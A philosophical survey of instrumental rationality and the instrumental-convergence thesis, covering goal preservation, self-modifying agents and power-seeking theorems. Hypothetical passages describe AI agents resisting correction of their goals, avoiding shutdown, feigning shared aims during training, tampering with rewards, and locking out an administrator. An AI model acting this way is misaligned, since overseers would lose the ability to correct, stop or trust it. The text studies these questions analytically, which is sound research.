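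An end still limits what an agent does during the gaps. Someone making a cake can stop to listen to the radio, but not for so long that the whipped eggs collapse, and she has to turn down a friend who wants help moving house. Tenenbaum thinks these limits explain whatever seemed right about the norms of stability. On Wednesday, the agent mustn't do anything that would make it impossible to deliver the report, but it may reconsider which server to use.

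Tenenbaum accepts a surprising consequence of this. Larry can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He chooses football and buys a ball and net for $200. Ten minutes later he changes his mind, although fatherhood requires an instructional DVD that also costs $200. Tenenbaum doesn't think Larry is irrational, because staying at home would have been a reasonable choice even if it had cost $200 more. If Larry kept changing his mind until he had too little money left, he would be irrational.

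Chrisoula Andreou, writing in Philosophical Inquiries, thinks Larry's first change of mind is already a mistake, because he could have had the same life and kept his $200. She argues that agents are responsible for how their choices add up, and should avoid sequences of choices that leave them with something worse than they could have had. If money matters to Larry, her view seems a better account of competence. But like Petersen's rule against taking an option worse than one already turned down, it only forbids wasteful switching. If Larry had spent nothing on football, Andreou's argument would give him no reason to stick with it.

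Andreou also thinks that "good enough" is too low a standard. Suppose the self-torturer would find her life satisfactory if she never turned the device up, but great if she stopped at setting 20. Staying at zero would then be irrational. Andreou proposes that when every option is worse than some other, as in this puzzle, an agent should choose from the highest category available, whether that is "great" or "bad". Tenenbaum agrees that we can sort meals or cars into such categories, but doubts that anything determines how to sort combinations of two ends, such as money and freedom from pain. If Andreou is right, agents have less latitude than Tenenbaum allows, though they can still choose freely within the top category.

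### Can an agent be guided by "do enough"?

Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, asks how Tenenbaum's principle could help anyone decide what to do now. Suppose someone wants to read *War and Peace* during a beach holiday. Whenever he wonders whether to read or swim, the principle allows either. Tenenbaum replies that "do it enough times" is all the guidance there is, because naming particular hours would rule out other good ways of finishing the book. He compares the reader to a skydiver at the open door of a plane. She has to jump before the crew close the door, but no theory could specify the second at which she must bend her knees.

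Mayr's second objection is harder to answer. Suppose a writer spends the first weeks of a project watching football, then adopts a schedule and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum holds that she was rational throughout in relation to that end, because she completed the book through her own competent efforts. But during those first weeks she didn't know she would later find a schedule that worked. If her rationality then depended on what she did afterwards, she couldn't have used the principle to check whether she was going wrong. Mayr would rather say that she was irrational at first and later corrected herself. This seems right if we are judging her decisions when she makes them, but Tenenbaum's verdict fits better if we are judging the project as a whole.

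Andreou suggests another way to find fault with particular days. A writer who spends today watching television may already be frittering away her year, just as someone halfway across a road is already crossing it. Tenenbaum thinks the comparison fails because a person can be crossing a road without ever reaching the other side, but the writer hasn't been frittering away her year if she reforms in March and finishes the book.

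Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, worries that the theory requires too little. Someone who decides in winter to get fit next summer already counts as pursuing fitness, though all the exercise is still to come. Since the end is vague and allows long gaps, she hardly ever has to make progress at any particular time. Paul accepts that agents can sometimes reconsider without harm, as long as they don't do it too often, but asks how they can keep from doing it too often. The best method might be to treat every lapse as a fault, though success doesn't require being that strict.

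Tenenbaum answers that people often need what he calls intermediate policies. The writer might decide to work four days a week. That gives her 208 working days in a year, so she can miss eight and still work her 200. A stricter policy makes it easier to stay on course but stops her from enjoying an unexpectedly sunny day, while a looser one leaves more room for procrastination. An ideally rational agent would do enough work without needing a policy.

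This comes close to commitment but has a different basis. Bratman argues that a self-torturer who planned to stop at setting 25 should stop there, because if she abandons her plan she can expect to slide all the way to setting 1,000. Tenenbaum objects that she may have no reason to expect this, since she might trust herself to stop at 30. Mayr answers that even a substantial *risk* of sliding is a good reason to keep to the plan, and that someone who could trust herself to stop in time never needed a plan. Tenenbaum agrees that an agent must adopt stricter policies if it expects to act irrationally without them, since otherwise it isn't taking sufficient means to its end.

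An agent's need for commitment depends partly on how reliable its later choices are. A person who procrastinates may need a firm rule to finish a report, but a program that reliably starts when there is just enough time left does not. Bratman's other reasons for commitment might still apply to the program, such as the time it takes to reconsider and the plans other people have made around its earlier choices.

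Haase doubts that a policy is just a long action with gaps. Someone can keep a policy of breaking up fights without going out to find one when nobody nearby is fighting. Haase also points out that apparent procrastination can have a purpose. A writer who never finishes may enjoy the work for its own sake, or be putting off a disappointing result, and so may be doing well at what she is trying to do. Tenenbaum grants that this can happen but doubts that it explains every case, since people also fail to finish grant proposals, which hardly anyone writes for pleasure.

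### Intentions without action, and uncertain success

Brunero argues that Tenenbaum's theory, because it starts from action, misses irrationality that occurs before any action has begun. Suppose a swimmer has decided to race tomorrow and knows that he can't take part unless he decides to register online. Registration is about to close, but he still doesn't intend to register. He is clearly incoherent, though he may not yet have done anything towards racing. Tenenbaum can describe the swimmer's intention as a gap at the start of an action, but Brunero doubts that there can be a gap if no active part ever follows it. He suggests that the theory should start from intentions about the future as well as from actions.

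Tenenbaum replies that the swimmer has already begun to pursue his end if he has, say, turned down a party because of the race. If the swimmer has done nothing, Tenenbaum is still somewhat inclined to call him incoherent, but suggests that the conflict may be between his beliefs. If intending to race involves believing that he will race, he believes both that he will race and that he won't unless he does something he has no intention of doing. An intention without such a belief seems to allow more freedom. A climber might aim for the top of Everest while doubting that she will reach it. She might think she needs expensive equipment, buy cheaper equipment anyway and hope she is wrong. Brunero's suggested change seems simpler, and it still wouldn't commit the swimmer to the means, because he would be coherent again if he gave up the race.

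Brunero's other objection is that the principle about sufficient means is false. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. Blackmail is the only means she knows would work, and she refuses to use it. Instead, she lobbies the dean's advisers and writes a careful proposal, though she isn't sure this will be enough. She knowingly fails to pursue a sufficient means, yet she seems perfectly rational. An AI agent would be in the same position if locking out the administrator were the only way it could be certain of keeping its server, and it sent a request instead.

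Tenenbaum holds that Patty's end is to *try* to get a new colleague, rather than to get one, and that lobbying is sufficient for trying. Brunero objects that this would excuse too much. If Patty could secure the post by collecting a form from the mathematics building, but stayed away because of an irrational fear of the place, she could still say that she was only trying, though she seems to be pursuing her end irrationally. Tenenbaum replies that whether she is instrumentally irrational depends on how the fear affects her. She may have lost control of her actions, or falsely believe that the building is dangerous, but neither is a fault in how she relates means to ends. If she finds the building so unpleasant that avoiding it has become one of her ends, he thinks no theory of instrumental rationality should criticise her. He is less sure what to say if she stays away against her better judgement.

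This idea of trying matters because agents rarely know that their means will work. On Tenenbaum's account, an agent with an 80 percent chance of delivering its report would only be trying to deliver it. Paul finds this implausible. Someone trying to run a marathon skips a party the night before because it would stop her from finishing, even though it wouldn't stop her from trying, so her standards seem to come from the marathon itself.

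Tenenbaum defends the distinction by showing that, without it, his principle is hard to extend to uncertain cases. If agents had to take whichever means was most likely to work, they would have to ignore their other ends. If they only had to do something that *might* work, a person who wanted a house could satisfy the principle by chatting to a rich stranger and hoping to be given one. He therefore treats trying as an end with its own standard, which is that an agent prefers the means more likely to succeed, other things being equal.

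This greatly reduces an agent's latitude. If the company's server gives it an 80 percent chance of success and a rented machine gives it 70 percent, and nothing else separates them, it should use the server. Uncertainty also allows an agent to pursue two options when it can have only one. In an example of Bratman's, a video game player is unlikely to hit either of two targets, so she aims at both, although she can't hit both. An agent unsure of getting either of two servers could likewise request both, even if it could keep only one.

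### Is there a separate requirement to coordinate means with ends?

Most of these critics take it for granted that rationality requires agents to coordinate their means with their ends. But Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a myth. As *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* explains, his objections turned out to be part of a wider debate about whether agents have any reason to be coherent. Philosophers who follow Raz appeal to the reasons an agent seems to have. On their view, if the agent has good reason to deliver the report and can see that the server would help, this explains why it should use the server without any further rule about means and ends.

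K. L. Sylvan accepts that rationality involves more than responding to apparent reasons, but denies that the rest has to do with means. Suppose you respect a housemate's privacy by knocking and waiting for an answer. Doing so is what respecting her privacy amounts to on this occasion, not a means to some further result. Sylvan thinks philosophers have mistaken a great deal of reasoning like this for reasoning about means. On this view, the values for the sake of which we act give order to our actions.

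A defender of the requirement can use Brunero's swimmer to answer both. The swimmer is incoherent even if he has no good reason to race, so his apparent reasons don't seem to explain what is wrong with him. Sylvan might call registering a precondition of racing, like going to the park before flying a kite, rather than a means. But the requirement Brunero defends concerns only what the swimmer intends and what he believes he must intend, so it applies under either description. Sylvan could still trace the fault to how the swimmer values the race, but would then need to explain why valuing it leads to registering, if not because the swimmer can't race without registering.

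The outcome of this debate matters more to the theory of rationality than to predictions about AI. An agent that reliably reaches its ends must take effective means to them, whether or not it is under a separate requirement to do so. Raz and Sylvan would deny that we can derive a duty of commitment from such a requirement, but the requirement is too weak to support one even without their objection.

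### Ends that leave little latitude

A deadline reduces an agent's freedom over when to act. If the writer's book needs exactly 200 days and she has 200 left, she must work today, but she can start with any chapter. The agent with the sales report must use Thursday's slot if no other machine will be free before Friday, but if two will be free, it can choose between them even under a strict deadline.

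An agent's latitude also depends on how well it has to achieve its end. Tenenbaum points out that many ends include a ranking of their results, so someone building a house will prefer bricks to straw if nothing else is at stake. An agent should also choose an option that is better for every end it has. A walker who wants exercise, beauty and quiet, for example, should choose the path that offers more of all three. Money gives an especially fine ranking, since more is nearly always better, but people still tend to aim for *enough* money because they have other things to do with their time. An agent whose only end was to make as much money as possible by a certain date would not have that reason to stop at enough. Without the date, it might be able to put off starting for another day and lose nothing.

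An agent that maximises a single quantity has latitude over its means only when its options tie. But it isn't committed to the means it chooses, because it must switch as soon as another becomes better.

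## Whether an agent may abandon its goal without irrationality

Bratman, Tenenbaum and the defenders of recalculation disagree about how closely an agent must keep to its means while it still has its end. An agent can also abandon the means because it has given up the end. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent with the sales report drops its goal of delivering the report, for no particular reason. It then has no use for Thursday's slot on the server, and no requirement linking means to ends obliges it to keep or defend the slot. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) supports a wide-scope reading of means-end coherence, on which giving up the goal leaves the agent as coherent as keeping it and using the server would have.

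The prediction that AI agents will seek resources and stay in operation therefore depends on the agents keeping their final goals. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to keep them, because goal preservation is itself one of the subgoals they predict. If they are wrong, instrumental rationality does not guarantee that an agent will keep pursuing any particular goal, or keep needing the means to it.

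### Ronya and the cake

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Philosophical Studies), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue, against Omohundro and Bostrom, that *means-rationality* does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends. They distinguish it from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons.

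One of their cases is about Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents her with it. As she gets ready for bed on Monday night, she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. The argument that she has done nothing instrumentally irrational goes as follows:

1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a means that it needs for a goal it has.
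2. While Ronya still has her goal on Monday night, nobody is offering her cake, so she isn't failing to eat any.
3. When she turns down the cake on Tuesday, eating cake is no longer her goal.
4. So there is no time at which she fails to take a required means to a goal she has.
5. Means-rationality therefore doesn't require her to keep the goal.

Broome's requirement of persistence doesn't catch her either, because she reconsidered the goal before dropping it.

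Supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis can't easily object that Ronya had good reasons to want cake and should have kept her goal for those reasons. That objection criticizes her ends-rationality, and they usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, which allows a highly intelligent agent to have almost any final goal, however pointless. An agent that chose its ends for good reasons might also find reasons to change them. So the case for goal preservation has to rest on means-rationality alone.

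Southan argues only that abandoning a goal breaks no requirement of instrumental rationality, not that agents will or should abandon their goals. Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually instrumentally rational.

But Southan, Ward and Semler also reject the claim that a rational agent *will tend* to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them, and the five steps don't refute that claim. People with an umbrella are free to walk home in the rain without opening it, but they tend to open it. If keeping a goal is useful and there is no reason to drop it, an agent that usually does what is useful will usually keep it. To refute the claim, Southan, Ward and Semler would have to show that the usefulness of keeping a goal gives a rational agent no motive to keep it.

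### Marian and the blue wall

The *delay objection* is that we should judge Ronya at the time she decides. On Monday night she still has the goal, and she can foresee that dropping it will lead her to refuse cake. Arranging one's own later failure is normally a fault. If the agent deletes the sales data on Monday, it is already at fault on Monday, even though the report isn't due until Friday.

Southan, Ward and Semler agree about ordinary means such as the data, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. An agent that has deleted the data will still be trying to produce the report on Thursday and will fail, whereas one that has abandoned the report won't fail at anything it is then trying to do. In their view, an agent can set itself up to fail at a present goal without violating means-rationality, as long as it will no longer have that goal when the failure comes.

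One critic replies by simplifying another of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day to preserve this goal, she will lose it and never finish the wall. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and by the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue. The critic accepts that she does nothing irrational on the second day, but argues that she is irrational earlier, when she decides not to press the button, because keeping the goal is then a necessary means to achieving it.

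The critic holds that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent later fails at anything. This is plausible in ordinary cases. Someone who has to catch an early train and believes she won't wake up without an alarm is incoherent that evening if she doesn't intend to set one, even if a barking dog wakes her in time.

The usual definition of means-end incoherence also supports the critic, because Marian meets all three of its conditions when she makes her decision. She intends the wall to be blue, believes that it will be blue only if she now intends to press the button, and does not intend to press it. She could then have become coherent by giving up the goal of a blue wall, but she goes on painting.

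Ronya is harder to fault, because she gives up her goal as soon as she decides to. Before her decision she hasn't settled on giving up cake, and afterwards she doesn't want any, so there may be no moment when she has the goal and has also decided against a means it requires. Marian, who lets her goal lapse overnight, is still open to criticism. This difference seems odd, but it follows from the wide-scope reading, on which dropping an end is one way to comply.

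A software agent might not be able to drop a goal as quickly as Ronya does. If it has to edit its own files to change its goal, it still has the goal for a few seconds after deciding to drop it. During those seconds it is in Marian's position, carrying out a plan that it expects to defeat its own goal.

The two sides agree that Marian needs to keep her goal if she is to finish the wall, that she knows this, and that she has the goal when she decides. They disagree about one premise:

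> A choice violates means-rationality only if it leads the agent to fail at a goal that it still has when it fails.

Marian may leave the button alone if the premise is true, but otherwise the ordinary requirement to take necessary means still applies to her.

The premise seems too permissive when applied to an agent's own destruction. Suppose that on Wednesday an administrator is about to wipe the machine the agent runs on, not realising that anything important is there. The agent could prevent this by sending a short message, with no drawbacks, but it doesn't. The report won't be delivered on Friday, but the agent will no longer exist by then, so it won't be there to fail. Under the premise, the agent is excused just as Marian is, even though staying in operation is clearly a necessary means to delivering the report.

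Defenders of the premise could accept this result. Self-preservation would then be no more required than goal preservation, and the timing problem would undermine much more of the convergence thesis. Or they could say that wiping the machine destroys an ordinary means as well as the goal, so the exception doesn't apply. But they would then need some other reason to treat goals differently from ordinary means. The reason can't be that the agent never fails at a goal it has, because that is also true of the agent on the wiped machine. The critic therefore seems to be right about Marian, although this doesn't show that Ronya was irrational.

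### What the goal is about

Another objection starts from the content of the goal. Ronya's goal is about cake, and it doesn't seem to mention whether she will still want cake on Tuesday. Suppose we restate it as the goal of minimizing the occasions on which someone presents her with cake and she doesn't eat it. She can expect no such occasions if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it. Judging by the goal she has on Monday night, she should keep it.

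Southan, Ward and Semler count no failures in either case. When Ronya declines the cake, she falls short of a goal she used to have, but not of any goal she has now. On this way of counting, giving up a goal is permissible if it leaves none of the agent's goals unsatisfied, even if it satisfies none of them.

The right count may depend on the kind of goal. Some desires matter to people only while they have them. Someone who wants a drink because she is thirsty loses nothing if the thirst goes away, and she has no reason to keep herself thirsty. But a father who wants his daughter to be safe would refuse a drug that made him indifferent to her safety, even if he knew he wouldn't miss the feeling afterwards, because he wants her to be safe, not just to have a wish satisfied. The count of zero seems right if Ronya's goal is like thirst, but if it is like the father's, abandoning it makes something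 she now cares about worse. Worries about advanced AI mostly concern goals of the father's kind, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

Some critics go further and say that something is an agent's goal only if the agent cares whether it achieves it. An employee who tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but who has no desire to finish it, isn't being honest. In a machine, the counterpart of desire would be whatever makes it choose the actions it expects to lead to the goal. The same mechanism would steer it away from dropping the goal, since that would lead to failure.

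Southan uses a thinner definition, on which a final goal is any end an agent intends to bring about for its own sake. Southan compares three agents. Ally is an altruist who wants to treat everyone's interests exactly like her own, Egon wants only to satisfy his own interests, and the third agent is an AI that wants to destroy buildings. Ally and Egon may care about their goals in a way the AI doesn't. But anyone who thinks they should protect their goals still has to explain why, and Southan doubts there is a good explanation.

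One possible explanation is that losing a goal can make a person's life go worse. Suppose consistent values make someone's life better, but she stops caring about consistency and adopts conflicting values. She has made a mistake about her own good, although on Southan's view she hasn't been instrumentally irrational. An AI might have well-being, but the thesis is meant to cover agents that don't, and they couldn't make this mistake.

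An agent that believes murder is wrong has a reason not to turn itself into a murderer. That reason comes from its moral beliefs, so it can't support a thesis about agents with almost any goal, since some may have no such beliefs.

The point about mechanisms describes many goal-directed systems well. But it holds only if the system compares possible futures by its current goal, and designers could build systems that compare them differently.

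### Three ways to score the future

Suppose an agent's current goal is to make paperclips, and it will make 10 today. It can then keep this goal and make 10 more tomorrow, or change its goal to baking cakes and bake 30 tomorrow. Its choice depends on how it scores these futures.

| How the agent scores the options | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts only today's results | 10 | 10 | Either |
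| It judges both days by its present goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keep |
| It judges each day by the goal it will have that day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 | Switch |

We can write the last two rules in symbols. Let *V*ₜ be the agent's goal on day *t*, treated as a function that scores a day's results, and let *s*ₜ be the results on day *t*. If today is day 0, an agent that judges by its present goal adds up *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all days, while an agent that judges by its later goals adds up *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

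The short-sighted agent is indifferent about keeping its goal because it ignores tomorrow. Several critics took the timing problem to be about agents like this one. But the agent would have to be extremely short-sighted, because one that judges by its present goal and looks even one day further ahead prefers to keep that goal. An agent that short-sighted would hardly be competent at anything that takes planning. Southan replies that the argument has nothing to do with short-sightedness, since it concerns what rationality forbids and not how an agent scores its options.

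An agent that follows the third rule prefers goals that are easy to meet. It wouldn't switch if it could bake only 5 cakes, since that would give it 15 points instead of 20. But it would switch to counting grains of sand, and it would score highest with a goal that gave the maximum score to every outcome.

Southan, Ward and Semler's way of counting failures doesn't match any of these rules. The agent can look ahead and take its present goal into account, but falling short of that goal doesn't count once the agent no longer has it. Neither keeping the paperclip goal nor switching then leads to any failures, so the options tie.

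The tie disappears if we count successes instead of failures. Even if paperclips matter only while the agent has the goal of making them, keeping the goal leads to 20 paperclips that matter and switching leads to 10. The argument works for requirements that only forbid failures, such as means-end coherence, but less well for an agent that tries to achieve as much as possible, the kind Omohundro had in mind.

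*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument about an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function and can predict when an action would alter that function. On this argument, the agent will never choose such an action, because it would then stop maximising the original function.

An agent that judges everything by its present goal can still occasionally abandon that goal rationally. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips today, and people will switch it off tonight if they find that it cares only about paperclips. They will leave it running if it changes its goal to making 5 paperclips and 5 cakes a day. Over today and tomorrow, keeping its present goal yields 10 paperclips and changing it yields 15, so the agent changes its goal.

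The agent can also be indifferent between keeping its goal and changing it. If it has no materials for making paperclips tomorrow, it will make none whichever goal it has, so it loses nothing by changing its goal. More worryingly, suppose its goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. It plans to obtain materials today and make paperclips tomorrow, and it is certain that killing someone wouldn't help it make more. It could drop the part of its goal about killing and expect to act in the same way, so by its present goal, dropping that part is as good as keeping it.

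But even a small chance that the restraint will matter can end this indifference. Suppose the agent counts a death as equal to losing a million paperclips, and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that tomorrow it could make 5 extra paperclips by killing someone. Dropping the restraint would then lose it the equivalent of about one paperclip on average, so it keeps the restraint. An agent that judges by its present goal is safe from this kind of change only if it doesn't dismiss the possibilities in which the change would matter.

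### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves results about agents that can change their own goals. It models an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives information about the result. The agent's *policy* is a rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. At every step, the agent can also choose the policy or the utility function it will use at the next step. Real agents would have fewer opportunities to change themselves, so a proof that the agent in this model won't misuse the ability also covers them.

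Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Type | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have | its present or its future policy | seeks it | caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | damaging itself |
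| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | avoids harmful changes | resisting correction |

The hedonistic agent follows the third rule in the paperclip example. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board.

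Their first theorem shows that making this change is optimal for a hedonistic agent. The model multiplies utility by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest total any policy can reach. If honest chess gave the agent an average of 0.5 per step, its total would be only 5. After the change, the agent is no longer interested in chess. It might not care whether anyone shuts it down, but in the worst case it cares only about staying in operation to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

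The ignorant agent is also indifferent to changing its goal, but for a different reason from the short-sighted one. It looks far ahead and cares about tomorrow's paperclips, but it wrongly assumes that it will keep following today's policy even after replacing it. If it considers switching to cakes, it expects to make 10 paperclips tomorrow anyway, so it scores both options at 20. If it does switch, it will actually make only 10 paperclips in total. The second theorem shows that such an agent may change itself or not at any step, since the change never affects the score it expects.

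A realistic agent correctly predicts that it will bake cakes after switching goals, and it judges that result by its current goal of making paperclips. The third theorem shows that if its first policy is the best one by this standard, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions in the situations it actually reaches. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse, by its current utility function, after some piece of news it might receive. The model assumes that the agent gives every possible piece of news some chance of arriving, so the new policy has a lower expected score and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function because it would foresee playing worse chess if it changed it.

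The theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster while making the same choices. This improves on the result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where the agent changes itself only if the change is strictly better, on the grounds that the effort would otherwise be pointless. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that its choices remain just as good. They also observe that Hibbard's result, which shows only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, holds even for ignorant agents.

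The theorem doesn't rule out other failures. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to get rewards for games it hasn't won. This changes the information the agent receives but not its utility function.

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation therefore works for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goal. The theorem doesn't show that every rational agent must judge the future by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues measure all three types by the utility function they start with, and they say it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by that measure. A hedonistic agent that gives itself a perfect score has also maximised what it was built to maximise. So the theorem gives no reason to reject the view that an agent is free to stop caring about its present goal.

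Southan says that the timing problem isn't about hedonistic agents, because it doesn't claim that agents gain anything by changing their goals. This reply is fair but leaves the argument without a clear example of an agent that chooses well and is also indifferent to losing its goal. The short-sighted and ignorant agents don't choose well, since the first ignores tomorrow and the second makes a false prediction, and the hedonistic agent isn't indifferent. An agent that cared only about avoiding failures at goals it still had would be indifferent to losing them, but it could also avoid every failure by having no goals.

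### Which agents people are likely to build

Even if agents can rationally abandon their goals, there may be good reasons to expect that they won't. One critic of the timing problem thinks people will probably build agents that judge the future by their present goals. Humans roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it somewhat, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that don't. The formal alternatives also look unattractive. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have that day would immediately give itself an easy goal if it could, and the critic doubts that anyone has satisfactorily described a useful agent that doesn't mind having its goals changed.

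Southan finds this prediction plausible and says the paper has a "narrow target", the argument from instrumental rationality alone. The prediction is narrower than Omohundro and Bostrom might want, because their thesis is meant to apply to any likely superintelligence, including one quite unlike today's AI systems. This matters less to someone worried about the systems companies are now developing than to someone who wants a law covering every possible mind.

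Commercial pressure also favours agents that keep their goals. A manager who assigns a report on Monday wants an agent that still intends to deliver it on Friday. If developers reward agents for finishing long tasks, agents that abandon them halfway will do badly in training. Even if an agent that gave up its assignments on a whim was coherent throughout, it would not be competent at them in any sense that mattered to the manager.

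But the same manager wants the agent to stop when she cancels the report, so pressure to finish tasks is not pressure to resist changes to them. If the agent's final end is to do what she currently wants, the report is only a subgoal, and the agent can give it up when she changes her mind while keeping the same final end. The difficulty arises when someone wants to change the final end. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers specify a realistic agent's utility function wrongly and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they instead build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value, it will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

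Training might also unintentionally produce agents that protect their goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, which may differ from the one their developers are training them on. If such a system cares about what happens after its next update, it may have reason to work out what the developers want and do it during training, so that they don't change its objective. Some researchers add that training may favour such systems, because pretending to share people's aims could be easier to learn than sharing them.

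The convergence thesis predicts that an agent able to change its goal will choose to keep it because doing so is useful. An agent that keeps its goal merely because it can't change it therefore doesn't support the thesis. For example, developers might fix a goal in code that the agent can't edit, and the agent would then keep that goal however it reasoned.

An agent with several final goals might also choose to drop one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the timing problem among the objections to the usual argument that AI agents will resist shutdown. It also points out that something can help with one goal without helping with an agent's goals as a whole. The same is true of keeping a goal. Suppose the agent wants to deliver the report and stay within its computing budget, but learns that it can't do both. Keeping both goals won't help it achieve both, and it may do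 better to give up the report.

How much the timing problem affects the other predicted subgoals depends on whether an agent counts it as a loss if what it now wants isn't achieved in the future. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that for any goal that needs a period of continued operation, a shutdown before that period ends makes the agent achieve less of the goal. The paper notes that Gallow, who thinks instrumental convergence is weaker than its supporters suggest, still finds some bias towards preserving desires, but its own argument relies instead on the premise that the agent counts the lower achievement as a loss. An agent that judges the future by its present goal will do so, and has the same reason to avoid losing the goal as to avoid being shut down. If we treat a shutdown as the end of an agent's goals, an agent that stops counting a goal's failures once the goal is gone has no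 such reason to avoid either.

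## Whether useful subgoals will actually be pursued and protected

An agent that keeps its final goal, and judges the future by it, has some reason to want whatever would help it achieve that goal. It may have better reasons to do something else. Thorstad thinks that arguments about dangerous AI tend to skip this point, and he separates three claims that they run together:

- *Goal realization:* certain things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
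- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom treats goal pursuit as following from goal realization. Thorstad objects that goal realization concerns one goal at a time, whereas agents usually have several. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, locking an administrator out of the calendar might help an agent deliver its sales report, but an agent that also wants its colleagues to get their work done has a reason not to.

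Whether pursuing useful subgoals leads to catastrophe depends on how far agents would go to achieve them. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad points out that most people don't find ruling the world appealing, so expecting to fail isn't their only reason for not trying.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that an AI agent may not have the other goals that restrain people. Developers could easily give an agent goals they didn't intend. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys.

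Thorstad accepts that AI agents will be misaligned to some degree, but some misalignment is harmless, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument works only if agents give little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or give some other goal enough weight to outweigh it. He doubts that the examples support this, because they involve very simple systems. He gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible means when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do halfway through a long task. Experiments with AI agents can test that more directly.

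### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power without assuming much about their goals. The best-known theorems are by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who published them in 2021. In their model, which Thorstad sets out in simplified form, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. Rewards lose value by a factor γ for each step of delay. The power of a state *s* measures how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to care about:

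Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the total from the best course of action starting at *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or walk into a hallway that leads to three rooms, and it must stay in whichever room it enters. The reward for being off and the reward for each room are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Being off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three.

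Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power on most reward functions, and that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. If the rewards for being off and for the three rooms are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are 24 possible arrangements, and being off gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an agent patient enough to ignore the short time it spends in the hallway will choose to stay on.

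These results cover a whole course of action, but they don't show that an agent will stick to any particular means. The agent's rewards never change, and it avoids the off state because that earns the most reward. An agent that recalculated its best action at every step would act the same way.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as gathering resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they give no extended argument for this. Power in their sense is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

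In another objection, designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. It can move freely between them but can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, designers have an easy way to retire dangerous ones. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then we can't predict much about what agents will do from the number of states, in Dreamland or in the case of shutdown. The objection seems right. A defender could answer that an agent that stays on can bring about differences that matter to it, whereas a sheep-counting agent can't, but that answer relies on knowing something about what the agent cares about.

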